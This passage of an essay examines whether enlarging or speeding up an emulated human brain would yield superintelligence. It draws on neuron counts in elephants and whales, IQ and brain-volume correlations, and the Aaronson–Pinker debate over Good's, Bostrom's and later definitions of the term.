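Nearly all of the elephant's 257 billion neurons are in its cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 45 neurons there for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. They suggest that the extra neurons process very low-pitched sounds or help control the trunk. The trunk needs a lot of control, since it contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle fibres, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*.

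An elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has fewer neurons, because its neurons are much larger. A brain's weight and total number of neurons are therefore not enough to determine how many neurons its cortex has. The elephant count comes from a single animal, but individual variation is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Whales are a more serious challenge to the idea that people are intelligent because they have so many cortical neurons. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the cortex, and concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people have greater mental abilities than whales.

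They used stereology, in which researchers cut the brain into slices, count the neurons inside small frames, and scale up. The main alternative is to grind the tissue in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain, mix them evenly, and count a sample. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) used this second method on a species whose neurons other researchers had already counted in slices. The human figures in the table below, from the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, show that the choice of method affects the count much less for humans.

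| Neurons in the cortex | Counted in slices | Counted after grinding |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Pilot whale | 37.2 billion | about 3 billion (predicted) |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high count for the minke whale on poor sampling. The researchers behind it counted at most 215 neurons in each brain, and their counting frames were probably so small that many contained no neurons. Mortensen and colleagues also counted only about 200 neurons in each pilot whale.

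This explanation is incomplete. A small sample makes an estimate less reliable, but it doesn't by itself make it too high, and the counts for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. The newer study also has weaknesses. It covers half the brain of one minke whale, and its prediction for the pilot whale comes from a trend among hoofed mammals. If the pilot whale count is too high by the same factor of four as the minke count, the true figure is about 9 billion, well below the human count.

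Ridgway and colleagues claim that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal, including humans. They measured neuron density at four places in the cortex and multiplied it by the cortex's volume. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that the density estimates weight all layers of the cortex equally, although the thick outer layer is nearly empty. If that layer makes up a third of the cortex, correcting the mistake lowers the killer whale's density by only about a fifth, which is too little to resolve the larger disagreement between the two methods.

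### Which measure predicts performance?

Biologists long favoured the encephalization quotient, which compares the weight of an animal's brain with the weight expected for its body size. Humans come first with a score of 7 or 8. But capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, even though great apes solve problems more flexibly, and the African elephant scores 1.3, the same as the camel and the walrus.

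Absolute brain size seems to be a better guide to intelligence than brain size relative to body size. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published results from two tests of self-control in 36 species. In one, the animals had to reach food in a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of bumping into the side. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than relative volume did.

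In a 2016 study by Can Kabadayi and colleagues, ravens did as well as great apes on the tube test, although a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Bird brains are very densely packed with neurons. The part of a raven's brain that corresponds to the cortex has about 1.2 billion neurons, similar to the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is almost four times as heavy.

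The number of neurons in the cortex, or in its equivalent in birds, is therefore probably the best single predictor so far, but it doesn't explain why ravens matched apes that have several times as many. Researchers have also changed the measure to fit new evidence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed adding the neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum together, but came to favour the cortex alone after the elephant count showed that the combined total would put elephants far ahead of people. If the high whale counts are right, researchers may have to change the measure again.

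Even with a perfect measure, the argument would have a gap. Each species in the comparison has a brain that evolved to work at its own size, but the engineers would be adding neurons to a brain that evolved to work without them.

### Larger brains among people

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores. A larger analysis in 2022 gave about the same result.

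Michael McDaniel found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and intelligence in 2005, but Pietschnig and colleagues think that researchers were more likely to report strong results than weak ones. Two 2019 studies partly avoid this problem by using UK Biobank, a large health database. Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test in over 13,000 people. Simon Cox and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 with a general factor that they estimated from four tests.

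It is easy to see what goes wrong if someone extends this trend to a brain ten times larger:

1. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so with a correlation of 0.24, a brain one standard deviation above average in volume predicts 3.6 extra points.
2. One standard deviation of brain volume is about 10% of the average.
3. A brain ten times the average size is 900% above average, or 90 standard deviations.
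4. The predicted IQ is therefore 100 + 90 × 3.6 = 424.

This number doesn't mean anything. IQ scores describe how unusual a person's result is among other people, and a score of 200 should already occur less than once in ten billion people. Nearly all the brains in the data are also within about 30% of the average size, so we can't use the trend to predict what happens at ten times that size. Similarly, if taller people in some group tended to run faster, we couldn't use that to work out how fast an eighteen-metre man could run.

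The correlation may not reflect the number of neurons. Goriely examined data on five women's brains and found no clear relation between weight and number of neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to rule out a relation, but they are a good reason not to assume that a larger brain has more neurons. Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that adding neurons would raise someone's score, because good health in childhood, for example, might improve both brain growth and test results.

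Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, pointed out to Pinker that the general factor in test scores correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, and suggested that it might still make sense well beyond the highest human level. Pinker replied on Aaronson's blog that the factor only measures differences among people, within the existing human range. He compared it to a pentathlon score. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or show that a superathlete is possible.

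Pinker is right that the correlation can't show what a much larger brain would do. It is still weak evidence that more brain tissue helps a little within the human range.

### Reasons to expect gains

Comparisons with other primates give a better reason for optimism. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, the human cortex has the number of neurons they would expect in any primate with a cortex of that weight. Gorillas and orangutans have about half as many. In this respect, a human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Human science and literature came with only a doubling of the ape's cortical neurons, and a tenfold increase would be more than three further doublings.

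Aaronson's point about the birth canal and the energy supply suggests that evolution stopped enlarging the human brain for reasons unrelated to any limit on intelligence. He adds that our ancestors would have gained nothing from a talent for algebraic number theory. The largest brain that could safely pass through a human pelvis is unlikely to also be the most intelligent one that physics allows.

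That makes it quite likely that better brains than ours are possible, but it doesn't show that adding neurons to ours would produce one. Human ancestors also changed in other ways, including how long their children took to grow up and how they communicated, and much of what people can do depends on what earlier generations taught them. Evolution enlarged the brain gradually, and at each stage the animals with badly wired brains tended to leave fewer descendants. The engineers would make more than three doublings at once, without natural selection to correct their mistakes.

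### Can anyone extend an emulation?

Chalmers thinks people could fairly easily get from a machine as intelligent as a person to one more intelligent than anyone alive if they had built the first machine by an "extendible method". This is a method that they could readily improve to produce more intelligent systems. A learning program might be extendible, because its makers could improve the learning rule or train it for longer. Ordinary reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent.

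He doubts that emulation is extendible. Once an emulation matches the brain closely, improving it only makes it match the same brain more closely. Adding neurons goes beyond emulation and requires another way to decide what to add. This is the wiring problem again, and the argument that an emulated brain would be as intelligent as the original does not solve it.

Chalmers still expects emulations to help. People might modify them to be more intelligent, or use them to learn enough about the brain to build something better. In a later reply to his critics, he adds that engineers could copy a brain by brute force without much theory, then develop the theory once they could easily experiment on the copy. He also notes that a small improvement is enough to go beyond human level.

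The experiments would be easier to run on an emulation than on a living brain. An engineer could add a million neurons to one copy, let it study for a simulated year, test it, and delete the new neurons if they made it worse. At a thousand times normal speed, each trial would take about nine hours. But if the emulations are conscious, some of the failed versions might suffer. The engineers would also need a test of the abilities they wanted, and a brain that improved on the test might have become worse at something untested, such as physics.

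The attempts might all fail. Chalmers allows that the human brain could be at a "local maximum", meaning no easy series of changes leads from it to anything more intelligent, though he doesn't find this very plausible. The many parts of a mature human brain grew to suit one another, so most random changes would probably do harm. But a local maximum requires that no small change improves intelligence, which is a much stronger claim. The small advantage of larger brains within the human range counts slightly against that claim.

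Someone who agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that no mind differs in kind from ours would expect even a successful enlargement to add only memory and speed. Shanahan (2012) counts a machine as significantly more cognitively sophisticated than a person only if nobody could get the same result by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. The duplicated brain fails this test, though a brain that the engineers had redesigned while enlarging it might pass.

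### Ten times larger and a thousand times faster

Suppose engineers give an emulated human brain ten times as many neurons and run it at a thousand times normal speed. If each neuron fires as often as before in simulated time, the emulation produces 10,000 times as many spikes per real second as a human brain. If each neuron also keeps the same chance of connecting to any other, the emulation has a hundred times as many synapses and handles 100,000 times as many synaptic signals per real second. These figures measure different kinds of work, and neither measures intelligence, so multiplying the increases in size and speed doesn't show that the emulation is 10,000 times as powerful as a person.

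Both numbers are useful for deciding how large a computer to buy. If synapses take up most of the computation, a computer that can run an ordinary emulation at up to a thousand times normal speed will run the enlarged brain at about a hundred times normal speed if each neuron has the same number of connections as before, and at only ten times if each pair of neurons has the same chance of connecting. On a given computer, engineers have to give up speed to get size, and better ideas might or might not be worth the lost speed.

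Ten thousand ordinary emulations at normal speed would also produce 10,000 times as many spikes as one person. They could interview 10,000 patients in an hour, which a single fast mind couldn't do, because each patient would still talk at the usual speed. One emulation at 10,000 times normal speed would be much better at a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before. The duplicated brain, running a thousand times faster, would produce as many spikes as the successful enlargement but would be no better at physics than one sped-up Einstein. *Superintelligence 5* points out that it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of an intellect by some factor.

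A dog's cortex has roughly half a billion neurons, so about thirty dogs together have as many cortical neurons as one person. They can guard a large farm better than one person can, but nobody expects them to develop a scientific theory such as relativity.

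## What "superintelligence" would then mean

Aaronson thought the word "superintelligences" would fit his group of sped-up geniuses. Whether it does depends on the definition. The definitions in use differ mainly in whether they compare the machine with a single person, the best person in each field, or all of humanity working together.

### From Good to the present

The earliest well-known definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually dated 1965), who called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

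Good compares the machine with individuals. This is a high standard, because the machine has to outdo Einstein at physics and Austen at writing novels. But his argument about designing machines is weak in one respect, because the machine doesn't have to outdo a team. Designing a new computer chip took about 400 engineers, according to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998). A machine could be better than each of them and still design a worse chip than they did together.

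In the same paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skills as well as science. "Practically every" improves on Good's definition, which covered every intellectual activity, because nobody can far surpass a competent adult at noughts and crosses. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they aren't intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

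His 2014 book *Superintelligence* changed the wording. It asks for an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. "Performance" might include how quickly someone gets a result, while "smarter" suggests something else. He also distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, takes this to mean what a typical human mind can do.
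- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to *Collective superintelligence*, their overall performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but, as Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, put it, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

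*Superintelligence 5* uses baking to explain the difference. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

The collective form of superintelligence again allows groups to qualify, but they must do much better than existing groups rather than individuals, because a company is presumably a "current cognitive system". This standard also changes over time, so a group that qualified today might stop qualifying once its rivals caught up.

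Some definitions compare the machine with humanity as a whole. In the 2014 book, Bostrom reserved "strong superintelligence" for intelligence vastly greater than that of contemporary humanity combined. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote similarly of systems whose capabilities far surpass "those of biological humanity as a whole".

Current usage is closer to Good's. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human capabilities across nearly all cognitive domains. An October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. A machine better than every living physicist might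 still get less done in a year than all physicists combined.

### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to the systems from earlier sections. "Best person" covers Good's definition, Bostrom's 1998 definition and the usage of 2025 and 2026. "Everyone" covers strong superintelligence.

| | Best person in nearly every field | Speed | Collective | Quality | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
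| Exact emulation at normal speed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Einstein, 1,000 times faster | Probably not | Yes | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Mediocre scientist, 1,000 times faster | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A million cooperating Einsteins | Probably not | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Brain with ten times the neurons | Unknown | No | No | Only if the new neurons help | Unknown |

An exact emulation of Einstein would not be a superintelligence by any of these definitions, because Einstein himself wasn't one, even though he was better at physics than almost anyone. The emulation would count as "artificial general intelligence" in Google DeepMind's sense of AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from a 2025 statement. An exact emulation of an ordinary office worker would probably count too.

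The sped-up Einstein is a speed superintelligence by definition. To pass the "best person" test, he would also have to write better novels than Austen and prove better theorems than Ramanujan. He would have a thousand years of practice for each calendar year, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. Speed would probably improve his social skills a little, because he could spend an hour of his own time choosing each reply. But it wouldn't help him understand people who still puzzled him after long thought.

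The emulated Einstein would fall well short of humanity as a whole. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018. He does a thousand years of research each year, so to match them he would have to achieve almost 9,000 times as much per hour of work as the average researcher. Einstein was perhaps that productive in physics in 1905, but not in medicine or chemical engineering.

Davis's mediocre scientist of 1910 is the hardest case to classify. Speeding him up makes him a speed superintelligence, because he can do what a typical human mind can do, much faster. He fails every other test in the table, though the result under Bostrom's general definition of 2014 depends on how it is read. He greatly exceeds humans in nearly everything if "cognitive performance" means output per day and "humans" means ordinary people, but not if "cognitive performance" means the best work he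 can ever produce. So two people could know everything about this machine and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

Most people would probably say that a sped-up ordinary mind isn't superintelligent. That suggests that Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence is too broad, or at least that it doesn't capture what people find impressive about Aaronson's example, which is mostly that the mind is Einstein's.

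### A million copies

A million Einsteins at normal speed do a million years of work in a year, a thousand times as much as the sped-up one. They can divide a job as a large accounting firm does, which AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* calls aggregation. But some jobs are hard to divide. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, one person working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner.

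The same post suggests that anything a group can do, a comparably fast individual can do at least as well. It names one apparent exception: people in a group often have different knowledge and approaches. (Interviewing thousands of patients at once is another.) Newly made copies of Einstein all have the same knowledge and approach, so they start without the main advantage of a group, though they would diverge as they worked on different things. Their other advantages are that nobody would have to train them and that they would largely agree on their goals.

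Adding thinkers may also produce less than expected. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology using four lists, and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He concluded that the scientific community can't absorb most of what it produces, and that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing.

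This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who lists the great advances of each period may pick a similar number every time, whatever scientists achieved. The number per scientist would then fall as science grew, even if each scientist stayed as productive. Another commenter pointed out that each modern discovery rests on many layers of smaller ones that such lists leave out, and doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Still, if scientists already have trouble keeping up with each other's results, a million more of them would make the problem worse.

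So the million Einsteins might be a collective superintelligence, or they might only be a large group of very good physicists. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes them because, like a company, they aren't a single intellect. He did allow a superintelligence to consist of networked computers, so his definition would no longer exclude the copies if someone linked them closely enough to make one mind. He didn't specify how closely they would have to be linked.

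Aaronson's group is a better candidate for superintelligence than any case in the table. It includes Austen, Ramanujan and von Neumann as well as Einstein, so its members differ from the start, and all run a thousand times faster. The group would probably far surpass any one person in mathematics, physics and fiction. To do so in nearly every field, it would also need experts in other areas, such as law and surgery.

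### Counting neurons

One commenter on Aaronson's blog proposed a definition that the enlarged brain could meet more easily. He would call a system superintelligent if it had about a hundred times as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, or the equivalent, and had been trained in all known science and mathematics. He thinks people are superintelligent compared with dogs because they have more neurons.

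The duplicated brain from the previous section is a counterexample. If engineers replaced each neuron with a hundred identical copies and gave the result a long enough university education, it would meet his definition, but it would have the same thoughts as an ordinary emulation with the same education.

It is therefore unclear whether the brain with ten times the neurons would be a quality superintelligence. It would be if the new neurons improved its thinking enough, but not if they only stored more facts. If they made it confused, it would be worse than the original. A clearer definition of "superintelligence" would not settle the question, because the uncertainty is about how brains work.

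### Pinker on superpowers

Pinker raises a more basic problem than the differences between these definitions. He thinks intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each doing particular things in particular ways, so there is no single quantity for a superintelligence to have more of.

Pinker's evidence includes Einstein, who "in many areas" was "no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein wrote that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction, an idea Pinker found neither prescient nor practicable. Bertrand Russell proposed that America, while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, should threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless the Soviets submitted to a world government at once. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for producing such ideas in seconds instead of years.

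One of Aaronson's readers defended Einstein, arguing that a nuclear war will happen eventually as long as rival countries have nuclear weapons, and that Einstein only said what would prevent it, not how to get there. This doesn't refute Pinker's point, which only requires Einstein to have been much less exceptional at politics than at physics. Aaronson seems to accept that, since he conceded that a thousand-year Einstein might write a thousand times as many tracts advocating world government.

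Mateus Araújo accused Pinker of moving the goalposts, but the two were applying different standards. Araújo didn't require a superintelligence to be perfect at everything, and discovering both theories of relativity in a couple of hours would be enough. But Bostrom's 1998 definition requires general wisdom and social skills, so under that definition bad political judgement counts against the sped-up Einstein.

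Pinker compares "superintelligence" to Superman's "superpower", and considers both concepts useless for understanding machines. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, great strength, X-ray vision and so on, and would recognise someone who had it. But no single advanced physiology produces all these abilities. Planes fly and X-ray machines show what is inside things, using different technologies. Steroids make people faster and stronger, but nobody thinks larger doses would turn someone into Superman.

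Aaronson replied that people a few centuries ago would have thought we had superpowers, because we can summon any of several billion people onto a handheld screen. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a machine for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone would expect one device to do such different things, as if a single "superpower" explained them all.

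Steven Pinker called artificial general intelligence incoherent in the way that a "general machine" is incoherent (*Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023*, 2023). The computer is a good counterexample because it is fairly close to being a general machine. But its versatility comes from a single mechanism, the ability to carry out whatever instructions people store in it. Someone who expects one machine to have every intellectual ability should identify a comparable mechanism or explain why none is needed.

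An emulation copies all the mechanisms in a brain, however many there are, so it doesn't depend on their being one thing. Even if Pinker is completely right about mechanisms, Aaronson's emulated Einstein would still work out relativity in less than a week.

A blogger who shares Pinker's interest in mechanisms reached a similar compromise in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022). He dislikes definitions that don't mention any mechanism, but he granted that intellectual superpowers are a coherent idea, even though nobody knows much about how they would work. He also thought it almost inevitable that people will one day be as far beyond us as Mark Twain's Connecticut engineer was beyond King Arthur's court. That engineer had an ordinary brain and knew some nineteenth-century science, so this kind of superiority doesn't require a better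 mind.

### What "coherent" means

Aaronson and Pinker disagreed partly because they used "coherent" differently. Aaronson calls a concept coherent if people could recognise an example when they saw one. Pinker said that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and comes from our "own unconstrained imagination". A concept can be coherent in Aaronson's sense and incoherent in Pinker's, and "superpower" may be an example.

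Aaronson also suggested looking for a mind that surpassed von Neumann by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person, in understanding and insight and not just in memory or calculating speed. People could probably recognise such a mind in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Recognising it in politics would be harder, because a brilliant plan and a foolish one may look equally strange until someone tries them.

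Aaronson concluded that he did not find superintelligence "inherently incoherent" and saw no reason of physics or logic why it couldn't exist. He said that whether it can or will exist depends on technology and biology. A commenter, Max, mistakenly attributed this passage to Pinker and asked what he and Aaronson still disagreed about. Pinker never conceded that much.

Another commenter, Aryeh Englander, asked why it matters whether the concept of superintelligence is coherent. He imagined an AI as good as the best people at long-term planning, science, engineering and manipulating others, and able to copy itself millions of times or think much faster than people. He argued that this would be enough to worry safety researchers, whether or not the concept was coherent. He seems right, because people can prepare for a danger without agreeing on exactly where it begins.

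### Extrapolating from test scores

Pinker accepts *g*, the general factor in people's test scores, as a measurement. Sarah Constantin used this measurement to challenge him, suggesting that *g* might still make sense well beyond the human range, though she didn't extend it to infinity.

The statistics behind *g* are fairly simple. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* discusses the SAT, an American university entrance exam, on which the correlation between mathematics and verbal scores is 0.72. When several tests all correlate positively, a single number for each person can summarise much of the variation. If there are $k$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the best such number accounts for this share of the total variation:

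$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

For the two parts of the SAT this gives 1.72/2, or 86%. For ten tests with correlations of 0.5, it gives 55%.

The formula doesn't explain why the scores correlate. They might all depend on one thing in the brain, or on many things that tend to go together, such as good nutrition and good schools. The same essay compares IQ with an imaginary "football quotient", which would be a useful measure of players even though two players with the same score could have different skills. Pinker's comparison with a pentathlon score illustrates the same point.

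He adds that if superintelligence means very high IQ scores, it arrived in the 1970s. A few lines of code could already remember strings of digits far better than any person, and the AI programs of the time beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary questions, analogies and geometric puzzles.

A sped-up emulation makes it even clearer that *g* is hard to extrapolate. Suppose Ann's emulation from the button games takes an ordinary IQ test while running a thousand times faster than normal. She gets the highest possible score on tasks that reward quick work, such as matching digits to symbols, but her vocabulary score stays the same. In the memory test, an examiner reads out a digit every second, but she experiences a gap of nearly 17 minutes between digits, so she may do worse than before. Scores that usually rise and fall together would no longer do so, and their average would no longer mean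 what it means for people.

If the examiner sped up the questions to match, the emulated person would get her original score on everything. If the time limits stayed as they were, she could also learn a great deal between questions. None of these scores is obviously her "real" IQ.

Constantin's argument therefore doesn't work for speed, though a similar argument might work for a brain that thought better. Such a brain might remember more, reason more accurately and learn faster all at once, and a single number might be useful for describing how much it had improved. People would have to test the brain to find out whether it was.

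### Whether GPT-3 has an IQ

Pinker thought it made no sense to ask for GPT-3's IQ. Aaronson disagreed, because an examiner could adapt the test, as they would have to for a dolphin. He thought dolphins would score higher than cows on any reasonable version.

Aaronson also noted that language models first struggled with basic arithmetic, then with multi-step word problems. By 2022 they had largely mastered word problems up to high-school level but still failed at elite competitions. People learn mathematics in the same order, which he thought would be a bizarre coincidence unless there was such a thing as mathematical ability and the models were getting more of it.

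Ernest Davis replied that AI systems hadn't learned mathematics in that order. No student learns mathematics the way they did. GPT-3 did much worse on problems with two operations and one-digit numbers, such as (1+7)×3, than on a single operation with four-digit numbers. Another system could solve extremely complicated integrals, but only if the variable was called x and the numbers were π or whole numbers between −5 and 5. It also had no concept of a function.

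Aaronson was right that the models would soon get further. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Davis's examples still show that a machine can be very good at hard mathematics before it is reliable at easy mathematics, so it is risky to infer one from the other.

### Better without a single scale

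Kelly, a technology writer, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that there is no good single scale. Someone could list every kind of task, give each a weight and score a system's intelligence at 3.56, but different weights would be just as reasonable and might give a very different score.

Suppose Einstein scores 10 for physics and 3 for novels, while Austen scores 1 and 10. Einstein wins by 7.9 to 3.7 if physics counts for 70% of the total, but Austen wins by 7.3 to 5.1 if it counts for 30%. The ranking depends on the weight given to each task, so there is no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall.

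But a machine that scores 12 on both outscores each of them, however the scores are weighted. So Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. A machine that is better than people at everything is smarter than people, even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions. Good's definition requires this, so it doesn't need a single scale.

Definitions that say "nearly all domains" again require weighting the domains, because someone has to decide which exceptions matter. A machine that failed only at noughts and crosses would still count as superintelligent, but one that failed only at understanding people would be harder to judge. The sped-up Einstein, who scores perhaps 12 for physics and 4 for novels, is even harder to judge.

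### Could a mind be better in kind?

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks that any mind anyone ever makes can differ from ours only in speed and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch draws on the history of other universal systems. A script with a separate picture for each word needs a new picture for every new word, but a small alphabet can spell any word, so adding letters doesn't let people write any more words. Similarly, once a computer can run any program, a more advanced computer can only run the same programs faster or hold larger ones. Deutsch thinks our ancestors' minds made a jump of this kind when they became able to invent and criticise explanations. In his view, people have made this jump and dogs haven't, and there is no further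 jump to make.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that a superintelligence might be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. It also means the "quality" column of the table must be empty, because a person with notebooks and enough time could eventually understand whatever the enlarged brain understood.

The comparison with computers doesn't prove this, though. A person with a pencil can carry out the steps of any program, including one that emulates a much better mind than their own. But like the man in Searle's room, they would be following rules without understanding the output. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that people could understand the better mind's explanations. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from being able to calculate them.

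Bostrom argued for quality as a separate form of superintelligence by pointing to differences that already exist. People do things that other animals can't, and some people lack a mental ability that most people have. For example, people with face blindness may have excellent eyesight and memory but not recognise their own relatives. They can get by using hair and voices, but running their brains faster wouldn't give them the missing ability. There might be abilities that all of us lack in the same way. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates the book, Bostrom said that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory, though they were harder to predict.

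Deutsch could answer that a face-blind person who measured enough noses would eventually recognize the face. *Superintelligence 5* allows for this by describing a quality superintelligence as able to carry out tasks that people can't do *in practice*. If a better mind sees in a second what would take a person a million years to work out, neither Deutsch nor Bostrom would expect the person to finish, but Deutsch can call the difference one of speed and Bostrom can call it one of quality.

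Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the others. The sped-up Einstein might spend a few centuries learning neuroscience and design a better brain than his own. If he succeeded, he would have created a quality superintelligence without becoming one.

### Intelligence in its situation

François Chollet's essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion makes a different objection, which two of Aaronson's commenters thought explained what was wrong with the sped-up Einstein. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. When scientists make a breakthrough, he says, what happens in their brains is only a small part of the process. They also rely on computers, colleagues, notes, mathematical notation and the findings of earlier scientists. He thinks our environment, rather than our brains, is currently the bottleneck.

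If this is right, a better brain in the same environment might achieve little more than we do. Someone with Einstein's brain who grew up ten thousand years ago wouldn't have discovered relativity. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein would need a good library in his study, and he would spend most of his extra centuries without new books by anyone else.

One commenter thought a superintelligence could create its own environment, as humanity has. This works better for a group than for one mind. Einstein could invent notation and write himself notes, but a society of sped-up scientists could also argue, specialise and read each other's papers, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

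Chollet is right that environment matters, but brains matter too. In 1905, many physicists had the same journals and mathematics as Einstein, and many were professors while he was a patent clerk, yet only he published special relativity that year. That would be hard to explain if environment were the only bottleneck.

The commenter who introduced Chollet's essay also mentioned the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, roughly, no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged equally over every possible problem. Aaronson had heard it brought up at least fifty times in 25 years and never found it helpful. Most of those possible problems are random noise, which nobody cares about. The real world has a lot of structure, and some brains and programs are better than others at exploiting it.

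### Do AI systems have a common factor?

By 2026 there were enough AI systems to look for something like *g* in their scores. The results are mixed, partly because people ask two different questions.

AI systems that do well on one test mostly do well on others. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on twelve tests and found that the scores correlated positively and shared a strong general factor. In November 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found one main dimension of general capability in benchmark scores. But it found a second dimension, which separated models relatively good at long tasks with tools from those relatively good at mathematics and vision.

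AI systems' abilities are clearly uneven by human standards. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues graded models on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Newer models may have a different profile. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue on philosophical grounds that AI will probably continue to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others. They conclude that we can infer little about a system's other abilities from a high IQ test score, and that we can't infer from a silly mistake that it lacks general intelligence.

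A single number can rank models even when their abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 for mathematics, and 0, 5 and 10 for memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models, but all three are far better at mathematics than at remembering things.

The common factor doesn't refute Pinker. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training, which would raise many scores together even if each depended on a separate mechanism. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children between five and fifteen because both increase with age, though different mechanisms produce them. The factor does count against his remark that it makes no sense to ask for GPT-3's IQ, since a single score can evidently be useful for comparing models.

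The unevenness supports him more directly. In 2023 he predicted that we would probably always have devices that "exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". That still fairly describes the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, though their results can't show what later systems will be like.

Little of this applies to emulated brains. Language models learn mainly from text and have a different structure from brains, so they have their own strengths and weaknesses. An exact emulation would have those of the person it copies. An emulation of a woman who was brilliant at algebra but always got lost on the way home would share both traits. If someone emulated a thousand people and tested the emulations at normal speed, the correlations between tests would be the same as in the original people, apart from chance variation.
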